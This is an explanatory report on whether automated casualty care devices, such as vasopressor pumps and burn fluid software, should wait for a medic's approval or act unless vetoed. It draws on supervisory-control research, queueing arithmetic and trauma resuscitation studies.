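# Act-unless-vetoed and recommend-and-wait defaults in automated casualty care devices

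## The two defaults and the medic's situation

Automated casualty care devices measure an injured person's condition and then recommend or deliver treatment, usually before the person reaches a hospital. They include infusion pumps that adjust their own flow of fluid, blood or drugs, oxygen controllers, and triage recommenders, which are programs that propose how urgently each casualty needs treatment or evacuation. Any such device needs a default for when no human answers. Under *recommend-and-wait*, which engineers also call management by consent, the device proposes an action and does nothing until a person approves it. Under *act-unless-vetoed*, or management by exception, the device acts on its own unless a person stops it before or during the action. The two defaults lead to nearly the same result when an attentive medic is at the screen, but to different results when the medic is overloaded,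 absent or treating someone else.

### One pump over ten minutes

Suppose a soldier has a fragment wound in the groin, too high for a tourniquet. A medic has packed the wound, given blood and connected an infusion pump. The pump measures the soldier's blood pressure through a line in an artery and holds a syringe of norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels). Then a second soldier a few metres away starts to choke, and the medic goes to him. One minute later, the first soldier's pressure has fallen to 50 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), below the target of 65.

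A recommend-and-wait pump sounds a tone and displays a dose with a button to approve it. The medic is clearing an airway and doesn't look round. If she comes back at minute six and presses the button, the drug starts then. If she doesn't come back, the soldier reaches minute ten with a blood pressure of 50 or less and has received no drug.

An act-unless-vetoed pump might count down for 30 seconds and then start the infusion by itself. How soon that helps depends on how the designers tuned it. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, built fast controllers meant to reach the target in four to six minutes and cautious ones meant to take seven to ten. On those figures the fast version brings the soldier to 65 somewhere between minute five and a half and minute seven and a half. The waiting pump, approved at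 minute six, gets him there between minutes ten and twelve. (These are design goals for a hydraulic test rig, so a real patient may respond more slowly or not at all.)

If the pressure instead fell because the wound reopened under the dressing, a medic who returns to the waiting pump finds a low pressure and a sounding alarm, and probably checks the dressing. If she returns to the acting pump, she may find a pressure of 65 and a quiet monitor, because the drug has squeezed the vessels around a shrinking volume of blood. The only clue is a dose that keeps climbing. The soldier has bled for the same six minutes in both cases, but the acting pump has made the bleeding harder to notice.

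### Shock and its treatments

The casualty in the example has haemorrhagic shock, which means they have lost so much blood that their organs no longer get enough oxygen. Most of these devices try to control mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, because it pushes blood through the organs. Lopez and colleagues put the common target in early trauma care near 65 mmHg. To produce shock in the pigs that supplied their data, they bled them down to 35 mmHg.

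Fluid, usually salt water, refills the vessels quickly, but it carries almost no oxygen and dilutes the factors that make blood clot. Whole blood restores volume, oxygen and clotting together, but it is scarce and needs cold storage. Some patients stop responding to either, and giving them more can then fill their lungs with fluid. Vasopressors can be used for these patients. They raise blood pressure without replacing anything the patient has lost, and too high a dose deprives tissue of blood. Doses need constant small corrections, which a medic with many casualties can hardly make by hand.

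This is why there is interest in closed-loop controllers, devices that measure a patient's condition, adjust treatment and measure again without a person in each cycle. The review *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* compares them to a thermostat. The comparison explains the mechanism well but understates the stakes, because an overheated room can cool down again but a pump cannot remove a litre of fluid it has already given.

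### Ten levels and four stages

The standard vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The report sets out ten levels of automation, from the human doing everything to the machine doing everything. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reprints the scale. The table below keeps the scale's wording for levels 5 to 7 and paraphrases the rest. Its right-hand column applies each level to the pump.

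| Level | What the computer does | What the pump would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The medic reads the monitor and sets the dose |
| 2 | Lists every option | Lists all the fluids and drugs on hand |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Shows two or three candidate treatments |
| 4 | Suggests one | Suggests a norepinephrine dose, which the medic enters |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Starts when the medic presses the button |
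| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | Counts down 30 seconds, then starts |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans" | Starts, then displays the change |
| 8 | Informs the human only on request | Records the change in a log |
| 9 | Informs the human only if the computer so decides | Displays only the changes its software ranks as important |
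| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Runs with no stop control |

Cummings and Mitchell equate management by consent with level 5 and management by exception with level 6, so the two defaults are one step apart on the scale. If the medic doesn't respond, a level 6 device acts, whereas a level 5 device does not.

However, a single number for a whole device hides differences between the stages of its task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that most tasks have four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan explain in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that each stage can have its own level of automation. The two pumps in the example both read the pressure, compare it with the target and arrive at the same dose, so they differ only in the fourth stage.

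If the pressure sensor sits 20 centimetres too high, it reads about 15 mmHg too low, and both pumps will arrive at a dose the soldier doesn't need. The approval step catches the error only if the medic goes back to the first stage and looks at the soldier. If she bases her approval on the same wrong reading, the step only adds delay.

### Two designs under one name

Engineers use the term "management by exception" for two different kinds of machine. One kind announces an action and leaves a veto window in which a person can cancel it. In a drone simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, a box appeared on the screen up to 30 seconds before a drone armed or fired a weapon, and the operator could veto the action. The Patriot air defence missile, a real system, requires an operator to approve each launch in its semi-automatic mode, but in its automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject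 one. Cummings and colleagues judge 15 seconds too short to sort out the false targets that appeared on Patriot screens, and they link the automatic mode to the shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003.

The other design has no veto window. The device treats continuously, and a person can issue an override, a command that stops or changes a treatment already running. Most resuscitation controllers work this way. Johnson (2026), in *Precision Automated Critical Care Management (PACC-MAN)*, uses the phrase "Manage by exception" for a controller that keeps adjusting drugs and fluid within set limits while the medic supervises. The pig experiment in *Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation* and the rat experiment in *Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock* used the same type of controller. The US Army's adaptive resuscitation controller,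 described in *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems*, also adjusts its own flow rate with minimal user input. The nearest match on the ten-level scale is level 7, repeated many times an hour, with a stop button added.

A veto window is impractical on a device that corrects the vasopressor dose every few seconds, because the countdowns would overlap and no medic would read them. A slower device could announce each change. Lopez and colleagues mention one such controller, an earlier design that changed the dose every seven minutes while weaning patients off the drug.

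The two designs also fail differently. A mistaken veto only withholds the treatment, because nothing has been given yet. By the time a medic overrides a treatment, the drug is already in the blood, and stopping a vasopressor abruptly can make blood pressure crash. For this reason, one of the controllers on the Army test rig lowers the dose more gently than it raises it. But a medic who misses a 30-second veto window cannot veto later, whereas she can correct continuous treatment whenever she next looks. That is an advantage for a medic who comes back at minute six, provided the display shows what the pump has been doing.

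### Why nobody may be there to answer

Military trauma care long relied on the "golden hour", the idea that a casualty who reaches surgeons within about an hour has a much better chance of survival. The war in Ukraine has broken the assumption that casualties can be evacuated that quickly. The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* quotes Colonel Kostiantyn Humeniuk, the chief surgeon of Ukraine's Medical Forces, as saying that armoured evacuation from the combat zone is now "practically impossible" because drones find the vehicles. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that three wounded soldiers waited more than a month near the front before ground robots brought them out. The number of casualties adds to the delay. The review *Palliative and end-of-life care on the battlefield* cites an estimate of 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers wounded and 70,000 killed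 over two years, roughly ten times the total American losses in twenty years of the war on terror.

Medics often cannot reach the most forward positions. According to The Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*, vehicles may be unable to get within 10 to 20 kilometres of these positions, and the soldiers there have to treat themselves and each other. Further back, a few medics may face many patients at once, which *Overview of Wearable Healthcare Devices for Clinical Decision Support* describes as typical of prehospital care.

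Unmanned evacuation solves part of this but leaves the casualty without a medic during the trip. *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine's National Guard has received a robot that can carry three wounded soldiers with no crew. *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* (Newdick, 2026) describes footage of a large drone lifting out a wounded soldier, apparently for the first time anywhere. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that another soldier needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot could carry him 14 kilometres. A man in that state could easily need more treatment on the way.

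It is hard to say how long the gap lasts. A robot operator told The Kyiv Independent that a mission takes anywhere from about an hour to a full day, and a deputy battalion commander said that robots fail to reach the positions four times out of five. *Feasibility of evacuation from the front line using unmanned ground vehicles* (Halme, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher success rate in a simulated battle with Finnish soldiers, where 22 of the 27 evacuations that ran to an outcome succeeded (81%). But those robots started close behind the defensive line and had only about 500 metres to cover, and 70 of 132 were still lost to enemy fire or breakdown. The commander's estimate is one man's impression, but it is probably a better guide to the long routes that Ukrainian robots drive. One officer drove all three robots in the simulation, and he probably could not have approved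 drug doses as well.

Some planners want devices that can cover much longer gaps. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has a programme to build autonomous systems that find and stop bleeding in the torso with limited human help. IMPO's *Sensor-Guided Robots Could Boost Lifesaving Combat Casualty Care* says the goal is to keep a casualty stable for 48 hours or more.

### Overloaded, nearby or absent

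An *overloaded* medic is within reach of the device but has more decisions to make than attention to give them. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, twelve people each supervised four drones. When unexpected events came in quick succession, some operators ignored one or more drones and concentrated on the rest. Others tried to watch all four and missed most of their deadlines. One of these left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before he realised that it had stopped following its plan. An operator who concentrated on two drones at a time did better than one who tried to control all four. A simulation with twelve drone operators is weak evidence about medics, but the pattern is plausible. If an overloaded medic does best by setting some patients aside for a while, a recommend-and-wait device leaves those patients untreated, while an act-unless-vetoed device keeps treating them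 without the medic's supervision.

A medic *treating another casualty nearby* may be thinking clearly. She hears the tone and could reach the device in a minute or two, but only if she stops treating her patient. If she doesn't respond, she may have decided that her patient's airway comes first. Her silence is very weak evidence of whether she agrees with the dose, which she hasn't seen. A 30-second veto window is of little use to her unless she can cancel from where she is.

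An *absent* medic cannot answer. She may be dead, out of radio contact or 15 kilometres behind the casualty, or the casualty may be alone on a robot. Without her, a level 5 device drops to level 4, showing a suggestion on a screen that nobody reads. A level 6 device becomes in effect level 10 with a pointless 30-second delay, and nobody is there to press the override button on a continuous controller. Other people may still be near the casualty. A comrade with a short first-aid course may be lying next to the pump, able to press "approve" but unable to judge whether he should. Even a soldier with extra medical training may be busy. In the Finnish exercise that Halme and colleagues ran, the squad's designated lifesaver had to return fire before helping anyone.

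In all these cases, the pump detects only that nobody has pressed a button, so its designers have to write a rule for silence without knowing what will cause it. For a device that waits, the rule is a time-out, the point at which it stops waiting for a response and follows a preset instruction. For a device that is already treating, the rule is a check-in limit, the longest it may treat on its own before a person must confirm that it should continue. If the medic is absent, a check-in limit that stops the drug could kill a patient whom the pump was keeping alive.

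## Weighing delay against wrong treatment

The safer default for a given casualty depends on how often the device is right and how much harm a delay does compared with a wrong treatment. The small decision model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented except where a source is named.

### Break-even accuracy

Let p be the chance that the device recommends the right treatment, meaning one that would help this patient. Let B be the harm avoided by treating now rather than when the medic answers, and H the harm of a wrong treatment. The medic approves a wrong treatment with probability a when the device asks for approval, and vetoes one with probability v when the device announces it and allows a veto.

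When the recommendation is right, acting by default gains B, so the expected gain is pB. When it is wrong, the acting device does harm H unless the medic vetoes, which comes to (1 − v)H on average. The waiting device does harm too, whenever the medic approves the mistake, and that comes to aH. Subtracting one from the other gives H(1 − v − a), and the recommendation is wrong with probability 1 − p. Acting by default is therefore better when

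pB > (1 − p)H(1 − v − a)

This assumes that the medic never refuses a correct treatment, either by withholding approval or by vetoing it. Real medics sometimes will, and this would worsen outcomes under whichever default leads to more mistaken refusals.

The last bracket is the extra share of wrong treatments that approval catches compared with a veto. If a medic catches 60% of wrong treatments when approving (a = 0.4) and 50% when vetoing (v = 0.5), the bracket is 0.1, so approval stops one more wrong treatment in every ten. If a and v add up to 1, approval catches no more than a veto does and only adds delay. A later section covers experiments that measured how often people catch errors each way.

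With no medic, a and v are both zero, and acting is better when p is greater than the break-even accuracy, H/(H + B). The device needs to be right more than 20% of the time if delay does four times as much harm as a mistake (B = 4, H = 1), and more than 80% of the time if the harms are reversed (B = 1, H = 4).

The medic's absence also changes B. If she is two minutes away, B is the harm of two minutes without treatment, but if nobody is coming for six hours, it is close to the whole benefit of the treatment. Her absence removes the check on mistakes, which favours waiting, but it also makes waiting much more harmful.

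The value of p depends on more than the accuracy of the sensor. A device can measure blood pressure perfectly and still recommend the wrong treatment. According to Burns, Nolan and colleagues (2026), in *Prehospital transfusion strategies in haemorrhagic shock*, brain injury and tension pneumothorax (air trapped in the chest, pressing on the heart and lungs) can both look like shock from bleeding. p also depends on who the patients are. The Assessment of Blood Consumption score is a quick bedside test for predicting which patients will need a massive transfusion. *Every Minute Counts* (Meyer, Vincent and colleagues, 2017) gives it a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 86%, so it flags three quarters of the patients who need one and 14% of those who don't. If half of all casualties need a massive transfusion, as might happen after a bad explosion, 84% of its flags are right and it passes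 the 80% test. If only a fifth do, as might happen on a quiet day, 57% are right and it fails.

### Reversible mistakes and repeated ones

H is smaller when someone can undo the mistake before it does lasting damage. A medic can turn down an oxygen valve that opened too far, and norepinephrine wears off within minutes once the infusion stops, but extra fluid stays in the patient. With B = 1, cutting H from 4 to 1 lowers the break-even accuracy from 80% to 50%. However, someone or something has to detect the mistake before it can be undone, and if the casualty is unattended, that has to be the device itself.

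Repeated doses raise H if the same fault affects all of them. Suppose a pump gives ten small doses of fluid, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, ten wrong doses in a row practically never happen, and the pump can usually make up for one bad reading at the next. But if the errors come from a pressure sensor mounted too high, either all ten doses are wrong or none is. Both cases average half a wrong dose, but the harm may differ because lungs can cope with a little extra fluid and not with a lot. If harm grows with the square of the excess, the shared fault does about seven times as much harm on average. For a closed-loop controller, H should therefore cover all the doses until the next independent check of the sensor, rather than one dose.

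### The queue for one medic

A recommend-and-wait device waits longer when more devices send requests to the same medic. One medic answering many devices is a single-server queue, like a shop with one open till. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random, answer times vary around an average, and the medic takes requests in order. The mean time from a request to the end of its answer is then 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the number of requests arriving per minute and μ is the number the medic could answer per minute working continuously.

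Suppose each device asks every 10 minutes on average and an answer takes 30 seconds, so μ is 2.

| Casualties | Share of the medic's time spent answering | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 40 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 14 | 70% | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from five casualties to ten adds 20 seconds to the wait, while going from 18 to 19 adds five minutes. A medic could therefore keep up with approvals until a few more casualties arrive, and then fall far behind.

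The practical limit is probably well below 20 casualties. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which here means 14 casualties. The table also includes no time for the medic to bandage wounds or clear airways. If hands-on work takes half her time, the backlog starts to grow without limit at ten casualties instead of 20.

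However, this version of the queue is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that devices keep sending new requests while old ones go unanswered. If each device had only one request open at a time and sent the next 10 minutes after an answer, the mean time to an answer would be about 1.6 minutes with 18 casualties and five minutes with 30. The backlog could never exceed one request per casualty, but the queue would stay short because the devices would treat casualties less often.

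Many resuscitation controllers would need approval more often than every 10 minutes. Ahmed's *Expert Care, No Expert Needed* describes an autonomous system from Johns Hopkins University, tested on pigs, that works in three-minute cycles. If every cycle needed approval, the limit would fall to six casualties. Even with five, the mean time to an answer would be three minutes, so a typical approval would arrive just as the next one was due. In *An Automated Hardware-in-Loop Testbed for Evaluating Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers*, Snider, Berard and colleagues (2022) ran a US Army controller test with adjustments every 120 seconds and again with adjustments every five seconds. One medic could approve doses for fewer than four patients at the slower setting, and at the faster one a single pump would produce six times as many requests as she could answer. Such a device cannot run on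 dose-by-dose approval, although a medic could approve a treatment plan or a range of doses in advance.

### Requests that nobody notices

The queue only includes time spent waiting while the medic is busy with another request. She may also fail to notice that a device needs her. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in their drone simulation. Once an operator had selected a drone with a problem, working out and sending a solution took 81.5 seconds on average. Drones queuing behind another drone waited 35 seconds. When the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention, it waited 263.7 seconds on average. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of the total waiting time under light load and 72% under heavy load.

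These averages are rough. Only three people used each version of the software, the spread was nearly as large as the averages, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. The averages still suggest that the table above is too optimistic, because it includes no unnoticed requests.

Cummings and Mitchell revised a formula for how many machines one person can supervise so that it includes the waits. The original formula divides the time a machine can safely go without attention by the time a person needs to deal with it, then adds one. For the pumps in the table, that gives 10/0.5 + 1, or 21, almost the same limit as the queue. The revised formula adds the waiting time to the denominator. If every pump request involved both the average queue and the average unnoticed wait from the drone study, the limit would fall to 2.8. That is surely too low, since many requests would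 involve neither wait and a pump can sound an alarm. In their own experiment, including the waits cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

The version with the 30-second veto window had the smallest cut, 36%. Under heavy load, operators who instead received schedule recommendations took longer to notice problems. They had spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule along the lines the computer suggested. If medics behave the same way, a stream of recommendations could use up the attention they need to notice everything else.

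*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine studies of people supervising several aircraft or missiles. Operators who approved each mission decision and had some help with navigation could handle four or five vehicles. In studies with more automation, they could handle eight to 12, which the paper credits to management by exception. In the study that reached 12, though, operators still approved mission decisions, and the missiles navigated entirely on their own. Removing routine questions seems to have mattered more there than turning approvals into vetoes.

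### The chance of seeing a veto window

A veto window has the same problem, and it is worse because the window closes. If a medic glances at a pump at random moments, every five minutes on average, the chance that she looks at least once during a 30-second window is 1 − e^(−0.5/5), or about 9.5%. To have a 90% chance, she would need to look every 13 seconds on average, or the window would have to last eleven and a half minutes, which would also delay every correct treatment.

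A medic who sees the countdown may still fail to veto a mistake, so v is at most 9.5% here. If v is 9.5%, B = 1, H = 4, and a medic asked for approval would catch every mistake, then by the inequality the device has to be right 78% of the time for acting to be better, compared with 80% when there is no medic. A 30-second veto is therefore close to no supervision when the medic only glances over now and then, though an audible alarm would improve her chances of noticing the countdown.

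The veto window also reduces the benefit of acting by default. With ten casualties, approval takes one minute on average, so a pump with a 30-second veto window treats only 30 seconds sooner than one that waits for approval. With 18 casualties, it treats four and a half minutes sooner.

### What a few minutes of delay cost

The best estimates of B come from records of when bleeding patients received blood. Meyer and colleagues used data from a trial that gave 680 badly injured patients at 12 North American trauma centres one of two mixtures of blood products. Half of the patients had their first cooler of blood within eight minutes of the call to the blood bank. After adjustment for injury severity and other factors, each extra minute was associated with 5% higher odds of death within 30 days. In the trial, 24% of patients died in that period. If each minute of delay raised the odds by 5%,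 a delay of five minutes, the mean for 18 casualties in the table, would raise the death rate to about 29%, with a statistical uncertainty range of 25% to 33%.

Deeb, Guyette and colleagues (2023), in *Time to early resuscitative intervention association with mortality in trauma patients*, found a smaller effect. They combined two trials of treatment on the way to hospital, matched 1,504 patients and measured the minutes until each received red cells, plasma or tranexamic acid, a drug that slows the breakdown of clots. Each minute was associated with 2% higher odds of death. At that rate, a 24% risk of death would become 26% after five minutes. AABB's *Earlier Transfusion of Whole Blood Linked to Improved Survival* (2024) reports that the risk of death within four hours also rose with each minute of waiting for whole blood.

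None of these studies randomized who got blood early, and doctors tend to treat the most desperate patients first. In *Predictors of mortality available at emergency department arrival*, a 2026 study of massively transfused patients, 12 of the 22 who received red cells within 15 minutes died, compared with 9 of the 38 who waited more than an hour. This is presumably because the sickest patients got blood soonest, which hides the harm of delay. The estimate from Meyer and colleagues rose from 2% a minute before adjustment to 5% after it, as expected if sicker patients were treated sooner. But there may also be a bias in the other direction, since a well-run hospital team probably delivers blood quickly and does everything else well.

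The harm from each minute of delay is unlikely to be constant either. Burns and colleagues describe a study of 502 American combat casualties in which early transfusion was associated with much better survival. *Pre‐hospital transfusion of red blood cells. Part 2* breaks the results down by time. Of the casualties who received blood within 15 minutes of the evacuation team reaching them, 3% died within a day, compared with 21% of those who received it later or not at all. Transfusion at 16 to 20 minutes showed no benefit. The early group had only two deaths, too few to justify designing a device around a sharp cutoff at minute 15, but a steady rate of 2% or 5% a minute is still a simplification.

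Randomised trials give more reason for caution. Crombie, Doughty and colleagues (2022), in *Resuscitation with blood products in patients with trauma-related haemorrhagic shock*, assigned 432 British patients to receive either red cells and plasma or salt water before they reached hospital. Of those given blood products, 64% died or failed to clear lactate (a sign of oxygen shortage) quickly enough, compared with 65% of those given salt water. The trial could have missed a difference of up to nine percentage points in either direction. Still, if giving blood instead of salt water before hospital makes so little difference, giving it five minutes sooner may matter less than the observational studies suggest.

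The trial didn't test delay, since both groups received fluid straight away. The newest large trials don't test it either. *Prehospital Whole Blood in Traumatic Hemorrhage* (2026), from ten English air ambulance services, compares whole blood with separate components. The American trial in AABB's *No Mortality Difference Between Prehospital Whole Blood and Component Therapy* (2026) made the same comparison and found no difference in deaths among 1,020 patients.

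For tranexamic acid, the harm from waiting for a medic's response depends more on the time since injury than on the length of the wait. In *Tranexamic Acid Timing and Mortality Impact After Trauma* (2025), 17% of patients who received the drug within 90 minutes of injury died within 28 days, compared with 25% on placebo. After 90 minutes, the drug made no detectable difference. Twenty minutes after injury, a device that holds one dose could probably wait five minutes for approval without much harm. At 88 minutes, the same wait might lose most of the drug's benefit.

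All these figures are about starting treatment, so they don't apply to the hundreds of small corrections a controller makes afterwards, each of which has a much smaller B. The figures also don't transfer to vasopressors.

### What the wrong treatment costs

Raising the blood pressure of someone who is still bleeding can make the bleeding worse. *Fluid administration rate for uncontrolled intraabdominal hemorrhage in swine* reviews several experiments on this. In one, by Sondeen and colleagues, pigs with a cut in the aorta began to bleed again when their mean arterial pressure rose above about 60 mmHg, whether the fluid went in at 100 or 300 millilitres a minute. In another, all the pigs that received no fluid survived for two hours, while fewer than half survived after a rapid infusion. But in a third, pigs resuscitated to 40 mmHg survived better than either pigs resuscitated to 80 mmHg or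 untreated pigs.

That last result means that both defaults can go wrong on the same patient, since doing nothing and treating too much can both kill. The target pressure also affects H as much as the approval rule does. The common target of 65 mmHg, which the pump in the opening example uses, is above the level at which Sondeen's pigs started to bleed again. Human thresholds may well differ. Snider and colleagues set the rebleeding threshold at 70 mmHg when they programmed the Army test rig. The simulated bleeding speeds up for as long as a controller keeps the simulated pressure above that level.

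In people, the harm of fluid seems to depend on whether they needed it. *Permissive hypotension/hypotensive resuscitation and restricted/controlled resuscitation in patients with severe trauma* describes a study by Brown and colleagues of patients with blunt injuries. Giving more than 500 millilitres of salt solution before hospital was associated with more deaths and clotting problems in patients whose blood pressure had not been low, but not in those with low pressure. A pump whose pressure sensor reads too low would give fluid to patients who do not have low blood pressure.

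Even a correct reading may not show whether to give fluid to a casualty with a bullet or fragment wound. *Fluid resuscitation in trauma* explains that early, aggressive fluid can dislodge soft clots. It reports that patients with penetrating wounds and low blood pressure survived more often when doctors held back fluid until they had controlled the bleeding. It adds that simple life-support measures reduce deaths when the journey to hospital is long. Both findings apply to a soldier with a fragment wound who can't be evacuated until nightfall, so neither settles what his pump should do.

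Blood products appear to have a lower H than large volumes of salt water. In the trial by Crombie and colleagues, 7% of patients in each group had transfusion-related complications within a day. Nine patients given blood products developed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, compared with three given salt water, but these are too few cases to support a firm conclusion. Near the front, an unnecessary transfusion may do more harm to the next casualty than to the patient who receives it, because the next casualty may need the unit that the device has just used.

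Salt solution does harm more slowly. *Crystalloid resuscitation in trauma patients* links five litres or more in the first 24 hours to worse outcomes, and lists damage to the heart, lungs and gut among the effects of excess fluid. It also cites a randomised trial that failed to show fewer deaths when doctors restricted fluid. Spread evenly over a day, five litres is about 3.5 millilitres a minute. A medic glancing at a pump running at that rate would see nothing wrong, so she would also need to see the total given so far.

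## Devices that recommend and wait

A recommend-and-wait device senses the patient's condition, recommends a treatment and alerts someone. That person reviews the recommendation and accepts or refuses it. If they accept, the device or the person delivers the treatment, and the device then measures the patient again and repeats the cycle.

These devices differ in which steps they automate. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* uses the term *provider-in-the-loop* for a device that has its own sensor and pump and needs a person only for approval. The waiting norepinephrine pump in the opening example is one, and an early version of PACC-MAN also required approval. *Decision-support* software lacks a direct connection to the sensor, the pump or both, so a person has to type in the measurements or set the pump by hand. The table compares the norepinephrine pump with the US Army's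 burn software, the best-studied medical device of this kind.

| Step | Norepinephrine pump, nobody there | Burn software, nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Keeps reading the blood pressure | The urine meter keeps measuring, but nobody types in the volume |
| Recommend | Proposes a dose | Proposes nothing new, because it has no new volume |
| Alert | Sounds a tone | Prompts for the missing data |
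| Review | Nobody checks the sensor or the wound | Nobody checks the catheter or the patient |
| Accept or refuse | The dose stays on the screen | There is nothing to accept |
| Deliver | Gives no drug | The fluid pump continues at the last rate someone set |
| Reassess | Displays a falling pressure | The meter records the patient's response, but the software never receives it |

A device that waits for approval leaves the patient on whatever treatment was already running. The soldier with the groin wound gets no drug, while a burn patient still gets fluid at the previous hour's rate, which is probably close to what he needs.

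A recommendation can also go out of date before the medic approves it. If she comes back at minute six and approves a dose that the pump calculated at minute one, the soldier's blood pressure may have changed in between. The pump should therefore recalculate the dose before she approves it.

### How the burn software works

A severe burn makes blood vessels leak plasma into the surrounding tissue for a day or two. Too little replacement fluid leads to shock, and too much causes swelling that can cut off the blood supply to the limbs or the organs in the abdomen. Clinicians judge the dose mainly by urine output, because kidneys that make enough urine are probably getting enough blood. The usual adult target is 30 to 50 millilitres an hour.

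*Computerized decision support system improves fluid resuscitation following severe burns* (Salinas, Chung and colleagues, 2011) describes software that the Army's burn centre in Texas began using in November 2007. For an adult of up to 80 kilograms, the starting fluid rate in millilitres an hour is ten times the percentage of skin burned, so a patient with burns over 40% of the body starts at 400 ml an hour. Every hour or half hour, a clock prompts the nurse to enter the urine output and the current infusion rate. The software fits a line through the last three urine readings above zero to predict the next one, then proposes a new fluid rate.

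The size of the change depends on how long ago the burn happened, how large it is, what the patient weighs and how far the predicted output U is from 40 ml an hour. The software multiplies the change by

G = 1 − e^(−(U − 40)²/25)

At 40 ml, G is zero and the rate stays the same. The software proposes only 15% of the change it otherwise would at 42 ml, 63% at 45 ml and 98% at 50 ml, so that it doesn't overreact to small fluctuations.

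A clinician who refuses the new rate has to record a reason, and one who accepts it still has to set the pump by hand. The display also shows the total fluid given, with warnings at 200 and 250 ml per kilogram in 24 hours, so a slow overdose is easier to notice than on an ordinary pump.

The software later became a commercial product, Burn Navigator. Its maker, Belmont Medical Technologies, says on its *Burn Navigator* product page that the device has supported thousands of resuscitations since 2013. The Joint Trauma System's *Physicians Form*, a US military order form for burn patients, tells staff to start the device if they have one and follow its prompts, but to use clinical judgment when interpreting its recommendations.

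### What the burn studies found

Salinas, Chung and colleagues compared 32 patients treated using the software with 38 earlier patients from the same unit. In the first 24 hours of intensive care, the software group received an average of 9.7 litres of fluid, 35% less than the earlier group's 15.0 litres. However, the software group had also received 35% less fluid before reaching the hospital (3.2 litres compared with 5.0), when nobody was using the software. Something else had evidently changed between the two periods, perhaps a growing awareness that burn patients were getting too much fluid, and it could account for much of the difference in hospital too.

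Mortality fell from 44% to 29%. The paper reports this as significant, but a standard test on groups of this size gives a p-value of about 0.15, so chance could easily explain the difference. The analysis also covers only 32 of the 66 patients who started on the software, because it left out anyone with less than 24 hours of recommendations, including those who died early. The earlier patients also had to have survived their first day, which makes the comparison fairer, but it still leaves out the patients who deteriorated fastest.

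Urine output was on target 31% of the time with the software and 23% without it. The study describes this gain as marginal and attributes its small size partly to the staff, who on average gave more fluid than the software recommended. It doesn't report how often they accepted the software's advice, but urine output was on target more often when they stayed within 100 ml an hour of the recommended rate.

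Rizzo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Initial Results of the American Burn Association Observational Multicenter Evaluation*, used a stricter definition of following the advice. The fluid rate had to be within 20 ml of the recommendation at least 83% of the time, or about 20 hours in 24. Patients who met this definition developed burn shock significantly less often than the others. But the study was observational, and clinicians are most likely to depart from the advice when a patient is doing badly, so the refusals may have been a result of patients being sicker, not the cause. The same problem affects the urine results from the Army's unit.

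The device may also do less to standardise care than its supporters hope. *The Battle of the Titans* (Rizzo, Coates and colleagues, 2022), which compared 285 patients at five American burn centres, reports that Burn Navigator appeared to standardise treatment. But the volume of the main fluid ranged from 1.3 to 12.3 ml per kilogram for each percent of skin burned, a ninefold spread after allowing for weight and burn size. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between patients, and the study had no group treated by other means, so it can't show whether the spread would have been wider without the device.

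All these results come from specialist units with a nurse at or near the bedside. Even there, the cycle adds work. Coates, Rizzo and colleagues (2022), in *Nursing Documentation Variability Among Burn Centers Using the Burn Navigator*, note that the device's data don't transfer to the patient's electronic record, so nurses have to enter them twice. One centre in Arizona built its own burn software into its record system in 2023, as Richerbach, Islas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation of a Novel Decision Support System (BIRDS)*. That removes an obstacle in a hospital but doesn't help a medic who has no hand free to type.

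### Why burn researchers chose advice

Automatic burn resuscitation predates the Army's software. Salinas, Drew and colleagues (2008), in *Closed-Loop and Decision-Assist Resuscitation of Burn Patients*, trace it to a controller that two engineers built in 1981 and tested on a few dogs. The main experiment, done later, used sheep with burns over 40% of their bodies. A computer read the urine output of ten sheep and adjusted the pump every minute, while technicians followed a fixed table of rules to adjust it every hour for another 11.

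The technicians' group is a good stand-in for a recommend-and-wait device whose user always answers and always agrees. Average urine output over 48 hours was almost the same in both groups, but it varied less in the computer group, with fewer readings above or below the target. The computer also gave 10% to 15% less fluid, though this difference could be due to chance. When a person was always present, waiting for hourly adjustments made control somewhat less precise but had no other clear disadvantage. The experiment didn't test what would happen if the technician failed to come.

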